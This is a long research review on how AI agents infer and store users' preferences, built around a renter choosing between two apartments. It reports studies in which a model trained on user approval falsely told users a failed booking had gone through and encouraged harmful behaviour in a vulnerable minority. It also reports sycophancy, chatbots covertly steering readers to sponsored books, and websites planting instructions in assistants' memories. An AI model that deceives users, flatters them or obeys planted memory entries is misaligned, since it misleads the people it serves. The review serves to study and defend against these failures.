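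The path comparisons failed less consistently, in 6 to 69% of cases depending on the model, and the gaps were generally smaller. On four paths that changed only floor space or flight time, however, the average gap grew with the number of steps. It rose from 6% of the price with two steps to 17% with sixteen for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 8% to 36% for GPT-OSS. An agent that learns a renter's trade-offs through many small comparisons could therefore reach a very different estimate from the one the same model would give if asked about the whole difference at once.

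These results don't show which kind of question comes closer to what people want, because the study had no human participants and a model can be consistent but wrong. People are inconsistent too, as Slovic's casino gamblers were, and nobody has yet put Ford and colleagues' questions to people to see whether models are less consistent. The model also received each question separately, without its earlier answers, so an agent with the whole conversation in its context might contradict itself less.

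Some of the disagreement may be reasonable. A renter who can't spend more than $1,500 would give that as their maximum for both A and B, however much they preferred B. The formula would count this as a contradiction, even though the answers only reflect the renter's budget. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their test excludes firm budgets, though one of their apartment descriptions mentions staying within a reasonable budget.

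### Wording, order and the choice of model

When an agent knows little about a user, its assumptions about what they value depend on the model. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three models make 240 choices between hotel rooms for a user they knew nothing about, then estimated the price that each model's choices implied for each feature. For access to the hotel's club, the implied price was HK$849 a night for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B. An earlier study of real guests put it at HK$437. The human figure isn't a correct answer for every guest, but because the three models' figures differ, at least two must be wrong for any given guest.

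Swapping the order of the two rooms in each choice also changed the estimates. The estimated value of a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o and fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama, but barely changed for Gemini. Rewording the instructions also affected Gemini's estimates least and Llama's most. Reusens and colleagues tried several smaller models but dropped them, partly because they tended to pick whichever room came first.

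The length of a description mattered more than it should. Cutting breakfast and evening cocktails from the club's description roughly halved the club's value for all three models. Adding two sentences about famous people's boats and sunsets almost doubled the value of the harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. If one landlord writes "balcony" and another writes a paragraph about theirs, an agent may infer that the renter cares more about the second balcony.

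Information about the user shifted the estimates in the expected direction, but often much too far. When the models were shown three past choices of the more expensive room, their implied value for club access rose to 6 to 10 times the original figure. When the prompt described a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini picked the cheaper room every time, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of choices. When it described a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's implied value for club access was HK$92,562 a night, or about US$12,000. This figure is unrealistically high because price had almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices.

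A renter who mentions being a student may still pay $50 more to avoid an hour on the bus. An agent that turns that one remark into a rule, such as always choosing the lowest rent, will look very consistent in a stability test because it gives the same extreme answer each time.

### Preferences in the wrong place

Agents increasingly store users' preferences and reuse them, and early tests mostly rewarded this. PrefEval, which Zhao, Hong and colleagues introduced in 2025, checked whether a model still followed a preference after a long conversation. The preferences never changed, and following them was always correct.

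An accurate preference can still be unsuited to the task. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models stored profiles of invented users who liked, for example, jokes, emojis or a nickname. The models wrote formal messages for these users to recipients such as a tax official or a loan officer. Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each message. Bold type might be fine in a letter to the tax office, but a comic tone would not.

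One of the messages explained a user's rental history to a tenant screening company. The user liked answers from a comedian's perspective, so the model wrote that the rental history section looked "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention".

The models applied between 38 and 86% of the preferences they should have left out. Mistral 7B, an old and small model, had the lowest rate, but it also missed half of the preferences it should have applied. Yoon and colleagues then told four of the stronger models to use only the preferences that suited the task.

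| | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

One instruction removed most of the problem for two of the models with little downside, so they could often distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones but didn't do so unless instructed. In the two model families where Yoon and colleagues compared versions with and without reasoning, reasoning at length before writing instead made the models apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

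All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so memory wasn't what limited them. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) reports a similar gap in 16 systems, which often recalled preferences accurately but acted on them poorly, especially on health and emotional matters. Both studies used invented users and had language models judge the results.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested the judgment on its own. They paired a request with one stored preference and asked whether the preference should be ignored, taken into account or allowed to decide the answer. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. When the right answer was to ignore the preference, people got it right 86% of the time, compared with 6 to 38% for four language models. The scores don't show a clear trend with capability,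 though Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models do worse. GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4.1 (12% against 28%), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored lowest of all.

Their remedy is to have the model consider why the user phrased the request that way:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) · P(intent | memory)

This is the same kind of update as the one for the renter's remark about commuting. Suppose the agent has stored "commute matters most" and the renter asks for a quiet cottage for two weeks in August. Going by memory alone, the renter probably wants to be near the office. But someone who wanted that would be very unlikely to ask for a cottage, so the first probability on the right is tiny and the agent should set the commute aside. This method made the models about 35% more accurate at identifying intent and fixed nearly 80% of a set of failures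 collected from a commercial assistant.

A simpler precaution is to store the situation along with the weight. If an agent records "Commute 0.5, for a permanent home near the current office", it can recognize when the number no longer applies.

### Wishes inferred from how someone writes

When a user hasn't stated a preference, a model may infer one from their dialect or apparent background. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) asked six open models for restaurant recommendations in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. Each time, the model picked 20 restaurants from a list with equal numbers of American and Indian ones. Llama 3.1 70B picked an average of 3.8 more Indian restaurants when asked in Indian English than in Southern American English, and 5.9 more when asked in the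 Hindi-English mixture. GPT-OSS 120B showed no significant differences between dialects.

The questions weren't perfectly matched. One asked for "a good place to eat" and its Hindi-English counterpart for "tasty food". Someone who mixes Hindi and English may also be more likely to want Indian food, so a small shift could be reasonable. But the study didn't survey any speakers about what they wanted, and six restaurants out of 20 is a large shift based on grammar.

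Models should also revise a prior when the user provides better evidence, but they don't always do so. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who talked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits associated with a particular group. Three small open models inferred the user's gender or race from these topics. Some inferences persisted even when the user had said otherwise at the start, so a model could still internally represent a man who discussed clothing design as a woman. The researchers could correct this by adjusting the model's internal state, but only developers with access to the model itself can do that.

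These cues can also affect which neighbourhoods an agent recommends to a renter. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a study by Kantharuban and colleagues (2024) in which models' neighbourhood recommendations matched actual residential patterns less closely for Black users than for white users. Models also tended to deny using such cues when asked, so an agent's explanation can't be relied on to reveal the problem.

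*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that all ten models it tested linked two Black vernacular varieties of English, one American and one Nigerian, with more negative housing-related adjectives than the same content in standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models were comparatively positive about African Americans when the text named their race, but negative when only the dialect suggested it. A test that changes only the renter's stated race could therefore miss the bias.

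Dialect can also make an agent less accurate without pushing it towards a stereotype. Developers use reward models in training to predict which answers people will prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that these models predict preferences less accurately in African American Language than in mainstream white English. An agent built on such a model might need to ask some renters more questions than others to understand them.

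### When the renter's life changes

A renter who puts the commute first and then takes a job they can do from home may never tell the agent that commuting matters less now, which leaves their most recent explicit statement out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect such changes, using six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. A user mentions a life event in passing, and the event changes two to five of their preferences. Later, the model has to choose which of five replies suits the user now. Where a preference has changed, one of the replies fits the old preference.

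The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the 4,245 questions right. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the full history.

When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models exceeded 25%, so the old preference did influence their errors. But average accuracy was also low for unchanged preferences, at 27.9% compared with 25.1% for changed ones, so most of the difficulty lay in working out what the user liked in the first place.

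Li and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They also gave the models only the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user states the change.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six months | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
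| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, plus the change in one sentence | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

With the full history, replies based on the user's old preference made up 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's, though Gemini 4 Argon was right more than twice as often.

Cutting out the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, so the length of the history wasn't the obstacle, and better search wouldn't have helped much. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event in 18.5% of cases, slightly less often than picking passages at random would have, because someone who writes about a new job, for example, doesn't use the words in a later question about apartments. Both models did worse when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations than when they read the conversations themselves,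 even though they had been instructed to record any changed preferences.

The program that generated the users also set the right answers, and a new job doesn't determine what someone will want. To check that the changes could be inferred, Li and colleagues gave three people the old preference and the conversation about the event for 60 questions. The majority picked the intended new preference from five options 87% of the time. Their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the event or recognise which reply expressed the preference. On the 42 questions where all three chose the intended answer, GPT-6 Astra got only 33% right with the full history, while Gemini 4 Argon got 76%.

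Real people's preferences usually persist through life events. To set the rate of change in the simulation, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again afterwards. After 17.5% of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of two points, the figure was 46%. The estimate doesn't include a comparison with people whose plans fell through, so some of that movement may be ordinary variation in how people fill in a scale. Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training.

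So an agent shouldn't rewrite the profile whenever the renter mentions news, but it should consider asking whether their priorities have changed. Suppose the agent is sure that the renter used to be commute-first, and takes 17.5% as the chance that an event has made them rent-first. It would still recommend B, since it should switch to A only if that chance is above two thirds. If the renter has changed, A would be better by 0.10. Finding out is therefore worth 0.175 × 0.10 = 0.0175, or $28 a month to a rent-first renter, which easily justifies one short question before signing a lease. A job at home is much stronger evidence of a change than the average event, so the question would be worth more in that case.

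### The same people two years later

Broad wishes seem to last longer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed the 530 returning PRISM participants the short statements they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI systems to behave. The share of these participants who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32% since then, but 92.0% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. When given the option to edit it, 46.8% did, mostly making small changes.

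People readily say yes, so agreeing with their own old statement is an easy test to pass. Writing a new statement without seeing the old one would have been a harder test. A statement about being honest and concise can also stay true for years while the person changes how much weight they give each quality in a particular choice, just as "I want somewhere affordable and convenient" could describe either of the two renters.

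The study also measured how consistent people are within a few minutes. Participants talked to four models, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The same model came first in both the ranking and the ratings 68.8% of the time. The model people rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72.3% of cases. Explicit judgments agreed with behaviour, such as which model someone wrote to first or most, only about 30 to 39% of the time. An agent that infers preferences from clicks or time spent on a listing may therefore reach a different conclusion from one that asks the renter, even if the renter hasn't changed.

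Simulated users are a poor substitute for retesting people. When GPT-4o played each participant based on their profile, it ranked the four models correctly overall. But when it held its own conversations with the models, it picked the individual participant's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It reached 40.1% when shown the participant's actual conversations.

### A stability test for an apartment agent

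Before testing anything else, developers should run the same query with the same model many times (Ford and colleagues used 15) to see how much the answer varies by chance. They can then change one thing at a time and convert each result into dollars per minute:

1. **Paraphrase the message.** The developers reword what the renter wrote, including in other dialects that renters use, and have a person check that the meaning is the same. "I couldn't do that commute" and "I'd rather not do that commute" are different messages.
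2. **Reorder the options.** They swap A and B, and shuffle longer lists. They should also try descriptions of equal length, so that a wordy listing doesn't gain an advantage.
3. **Change the question type.** They ask the model what each apartment is worth to the renter, then ask about the difference between the two directly.
4. **Swap the model.** They give the same conversation to a model from another company. Agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that the estimate is right, since all three of Reusens and colleagues' models valued club access well above what real guests did.
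5. **Retest the person.** The renter answers the same trade-off question a couple of weeks later without seeing their first answer, and then says whether anything in their life or plans has changed.

The first four tests need only a stored conversation, so they take none of the renter's time. Any change in the estimate beyond chance variation is the agent's error. The fifth test shows how precise an estimate can be. If renters who report no change typically give two answers that differ by $5 a minute, there is little point in tuning the agent to within $1.

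Developers should also count how often each test changes the recommended apartment. A shift from $29 to $24 a minute leaves B ahead of A, but a shift from $23 to $15 crosses $20 and puts A ahead. When the results fall on both sides of $20, the agent should ask the renter whether a commute 20 minutes shorter is worth $400 a month, because averaging the results would hide the disagreement.

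## Guarding against manipulation

An estimate can pass all five stability tests and still be wrong, because someone may have tampered with the renter's preferences or the agent's record of them. Manipulation here means changing a person's preferences, or the record of them, in ways the person would not accept if they saw them. It can be unintentional, since a model can learn manipulative behavior in training.

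Information can change a preference as much as manipulation can. The renter's form ranked apartment A above B until noise was added to the objectives. A scores 0.2 for quiet and B scores 0.8, so B ranks first if the renter values going from the noisiest apartment to the quietest at more than about $267 a month. Suppose the renter starts at $200. One agent gives measured night-time noise levels for both streets, and the figure rises to $300. Another agent, one that earns a commission from B's landlord, plays a recording of A's street without mentioning that it was made during roadworks, and the figure also rises to $300.

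In both cases the renter ends up sincerely preferring B, so we can't tell the cases apart by looking at the final weights or the renter's satisfaction. Few renters would object to the noise measurements, but most would object to the recording if they knew about the roadworks and the commission. "Seeing the means" therefore has to include seeing what the agent left out and who was paying. It is also better to ask renters about the method than about the apartment, because by then they may really want B.

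### Questions that move the answer

An interviewer with nothing to sell can still shift people's opinions. The best evidence is the Ohio State University experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025). In December 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 2,243 American adults to five groups. The form asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a legal way to stay and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country, with seven possible answers to each question.

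- One group only filled in the form.
- One filled in the form and explained each answer in response to a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- One filled in the form and discussed each answer with an AI interviewer.
- One had the AI interview first and then filled in the form.
- One had only the AI interview.

Everyone answered the two questions at the end of the survey, and most people had already answered them once. The survey took a median of about 14 minutes for people who had the interview first and 6 to 7 minutes for those who had only the form.

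The researchers measured polarisation by how much further each person's second answer was from the neutral midpoint than their first. People who filled in the form and then had an interview moved 0.064 points further from the midpoint on immigration, and 0.045 points further on tariffs, than people who only filled in the form. One point is one step on the scale, so this is a net shift of about six steps per hundred people on immigration and four or five on tariffs. Both effects are statistically significant, but the plausible range for immigration starts at just 0.007 points.

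The AI may have contributed little to this hardening of views. The fixed "why" question produced shifts of 0.057 and 0.024, which were not significant but were too close to the AI's figures to show that the two methods differed. Giving reasons may be enough to harden a view, whether or not anyone replies. The AI interview did seem to make more people change their answers, in either direction. It raised the share who did so by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs, compared with 6 and 3 for the fixed question.

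People who had the interview first showed a larger effect. When they then saw the form, they supported letting immigrants stay by 0.35 points more than the other groups did, though their views on tariffs were no different. Nobody could have detected this shift from one person's transcript, because these people had given no earlier answer to compare with.

Most participants would probably not mind being asked for their reasons, so this influence isn't manipulation. Austin and colleagues also point out that researchers can't say whether the quick answer or the considered one is a person's "true" attitude. But an operator who knew which way an interview tends to push people could deliberately use one to push them that way.

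Rewording a single question can also change the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game and then had them compare pairs of short paths. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", a second "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" All three groups had learned the same rules, so the wording was the only planned difference between them.

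Asking about immediate outcomes made people's choices follow the points earned along each path more closely. Asking about decision-making moved choices towards the path a skilled driver would take, but that change could be due to chance. Both effects were small, and each group had only nine people. In a follow-up with ten people per group, one question had a significant effect, but it pushed people towards a different way of judging the paths than the researchers had intended.

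The evidence is stronger for numbers on the screen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed a statistic next to each path, such as the points it earned, without telling people to use it. In groups of about 40, the choices of people who saw the statistic followed it significantly more closely than those of people who saw no numbers.

The researchers wanted answers that suit the algorithms that learn from them, but a rental site could use the same techniques to favour certain apartments. "Which apartment would leave you with more money each month?" draws attention to rent, while "Which would make your working day easier?" draws it to the commute. Developers can detect this influence by giving each wording to a random half of renters and comparing the two groups' average weights. With a single renter, the agent can ask both questions and treat conflicting answers as a sign that the estimate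 depends on the wording.

### Agents that learn to please

Developers can also produce a manipulative agent by accident if they train it on users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama 3 8B, a small model, and simulated users who gave its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down.

In one setting, users asked for help with a booking and the booking tool failed. They tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. This second tactic changes the user's preference to match what the model can deliver.

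In a therapy setting, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. This would barely change an average over all users, so developers need to check results separately for people who are unusually trusting or dependent.

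Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit and the model is now old, so the study shows that such manipulation can happen, but not how often it does in real products.

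More recent studies have mostly measured a milder problem, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), which stored profiles can make worse. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students. They asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a profile drawn from a student's conversations, and counted how often the advice avoided saying the person was in the wrong. The profile increased this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

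Because agreeing is correct when the user is right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, putting an invented user's profile directly before that user's message raised such agreement by 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. The models may therefore be reacting partly to personal context in general, not only to a particular user's beliefs.

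Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found less support than expected for a common explanation of sycophancy, that people reward flattery when they rate answers. In three large datasets of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

Sycophancy can create a feedback loop in an agent that infers preferences. Suppose a renter's profile says they love a distant suburb, and the renter says the train into town takes half an hour. The trip actually takes 55 minutes, but a sycophantic agent doesn't correct them. The renter books a viewing there, and the agent counts the booking as evidence that a long commute doesn't bother them. Developers can test for this by making false statements about listings, with and without giving the agent a profile, and counting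 how often it corrects them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longitudinal experiment that found sycophancy can have effects that outlast a conversation, even on typical users.

### Recommendations that somebody pays for

An operator can also instruct the model to promote particular products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so people who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

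| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

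The second column shows what share of the books people named as promoted really were, with a zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

Moving from search to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, so the instruction to persuade caused most of the effect. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

The models promoted sponsored books largely by making the alternatives look worse, either adding caveats to them or describing them flatly. They also wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book. The caveats and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of readers choosing a sponsored book. Presenting a book as a match for the reader also predicted this, so what readers reveal about their tastes can help the sponsor. But the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these links may not be causal.

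Afterwards, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, so a user who stands by a choice may still have been steered into it. An agent that treats purchases as revealed preferences would also record the sponsor's choice as the reader's taste and use it in later recommendations.

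The study covered a single session with cheap books, and people may be more careful about a larger commitment such as a lease. But the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, whereas a real advertiser would match products to users, which could make persuasion more effective. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier debate experiment, GPT-4 was about 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent.

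An auditor can expose sponsored steering with a similar experiment. The auditor keeps the renter's messages the same, moves the sponsorship from apartment B to apartment A, and checks whether the recommendation moves with it. Comparing the recommendation with the agent's own weights is a weaker check, because the operator may have steered the weights as well.

### Entries the user never made

Outsiders can also target an assistant's profile of a user without having to influence the user. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions behind website buttons that offer an AI summary of the page. Clicking the button sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, so they don't measure how often an assistant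 stored the instruction or changed its advice.

A single planted entry could change a close decision. Suppose a renter has said they would accept a longer commute to save $300 a month. The agent therefore puts the probability that they are rent-first at 0.82 and favours apartment A. B's landlord then plants a note in the profile that reads "my commute matters most". If the agent believes the renter wrote the note, and considers it four times as likely to come from a commute-first renter, the probability of rent-first falls to 0.53. This is below the two-thirds threshold, so the agent switches to B, which costs $400 a month more.

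The agent should have kept the probability at 0.82. The landlord would plant the same note whatever the renter wanted, so the note is equally likely under both sets of weights.

The agent can recognise such a note only if it has a record of who wrote each entry. An ordinary program outside the language model can label every piece of text as the renter's own message, a web page or a document, and link each entry in the profile to its source. An entry that can't be traced to something the renter wrote or did then stands out. The Decoder reports that Microsoft advises people to check where a link leads before clicking and to regularly review and delete their assistant's saved memories. Reviewing helps, but a planted preference for short commutes looks like a genuine one unless the profile shows its source.

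### Users who exaggerate

When several people's preferences decide an outcome, each of them may gain by misstating their own. In this case, the other users are the ones who would object to the misstatement.

Suppose the rent-first and commute-first renters from the earlier example decide to live together. The rent-first renter's true weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for size, and the commute-first renter's are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The agent scores each apartment with each person's reported weights and picks the apartment with the higher average score.

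| What they report | A's average | B's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 0.475 | 0.525 | B |
| The rent-first renter claims 0.65, 0.15 and 0.20 | 0.513 | 0.488 | A |
| Each claims to care only about their top objective | 0.500 | 0.500 | Tie |

The rent-first renter can get apartment A by exaggerating moderately, which raises their utility from 0.45 to 0.55. The commute-first renter's utility falls from 0.60 to 0.40, twice the first renter's gain. If the commute-first renter expects this and exaggerates too, the agent can no longer tell that they had more at stake.

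The agent could toss a coin and let the winner choose. Neither renter would then gain by lying, but they would end up in A half the time, even though B is better for the two of them combined.

Assigning university courses presents the same problem on a larger scale. Soumalias and colleagues recount that business schools used to assign places through bidding or a draft, and both gave students a reason to misstate what they wanted. An assignment is efficient if no other assignment would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Economists have proved that when people receive bundles of items, such as a term's courses, a rule that always produces an efficient assignment and never rewards lying must be a dictatorship, in which some people's wishes take priority regardless of what others want. Course Match, which several schools now use, instead has slightly weaker versions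 of both properties.

In Soumalias and colleagues' system, a language model can answer comparisons using a student's written description. This might make exaggeration easier, because a student can write that a morning class is impossible without having to make up consistent numbers. The tests can't show whether students would do this, because the simulated students described their assigned preferences honestly and every course had unlimited places, so students weren't competing for them.

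A single renter may also have a reason to lie if the agent passes information to landlords. At $29 a minute, the 20 minutes B saves on the commute are worth about $570 a month to the renter, but B costs only $400 more than A. A landlord who knew this could raise B's rent by up to about $170 without losing the renter. A cautious renter might therefore say that a minute is worth only $15, but an agent that believed them would recommend A.

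One way to reveal exaggeration is to ask each person for their weights before they know that the answers will decide anything. Choices they have made alone can also help reveal it. Neither check proves dishonesty, since people's answers also vary for ordinary reasons.

### How well the defences work

Asking for a neutral comparison before a recommendation is the defence with the most striking test result, and users can do it themselves. Maier and colleagues gave 12 models a choice between two similar flights, one of which cost about twice as much and came from a sponsor of the booking site. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%. A renter could likewise ask for the rent, commute and size of every suitable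 apartment before the agent recommends one.

A table works only if it includes a better option, and the study didn't test how real people would use one. In another experiment, the operator told the models to promote payday lenders, and users said they were in financial distress. The open models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues see safety training as the only remaining remedy for cases like this.

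**Separating elicitation from selling** would keep the sponsors' identities from the model that talks to the renter. An ordinary program would rank the apartments using the renter's weights, and any advertisements would appear outside the conversation. Salvi and colleagues call for tests of such separation but didn't run one. Their neutral chatbot gives an idea of the possible effect, since people chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time with it and 61.2% with the persuasive one. The operator could still leave good apartments off the list. Separation would give the renter less reason to hide what a short commute is worth to them, provided the landlord can't see the weights.

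By contrast, the usual alternative, labelling sponsored items, did poorly in a test. Labels and a warning helped people spot the promoted books but did not significantly reduce how often they chose them.

**Neutral wording** has been partly tested. Austin and colleagues told their AI interviewer not to ask leading questions or put words in people's mouths, and opinions still shifted. About half of the interviews broke the instructions, but nearly always because the AI asked two things at once. The study had no deliberately leading interviewer for comparison, so it can't show how much influence the neutral wording prevented.

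**Comparing the result with a prior form** can reveal a change across many people, and Austin and colleagues detected the polarisation this way. They also had a group that filled in the form twice without an interview, which showed how much answers change anyway. An agent with one renter has no such group. The form may also contribute to the problem, because people who have just committed to an answer may use the conversation to defend it. Nobody appears to have tested whether comparing weights before and after a conversation would catch an agent that was steering on purpose. Even if it did, the comparison alone couldn't distinguish a change caused by the honest noise measurements from one caused by the misleading recording.

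**Keeping a record of the evidence behind each inference** could separate them, if the record includes what the agent showed the renter. None of these studies tested such a record against manipulation, but *Recalling Too Well* (2026) provides related evidence about what it should contain. It examined assistants that store memories of conversations with users who hold mistaken views. With one memory system, later sycophancy fell from 24.8% to 15.7% on moral questions and from 8.5% to 3.6% on science questions when the assistant had challenged the user's mistake in the original conversation. Users' own retractions were also a strong corrective signal. A profile should therefore keep the agent's objections and the renter's changes of mind along with the original claims.

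*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes limiting what a profile can influence through "bounded personalization", in which models adapt to each user within safety rules that apply to everyone. This proposal is untested. For an apartment agent, one such rule could be that no profile entry, whatever its source, can stop the agent from showing a cheaper apartment with a shorter commute.
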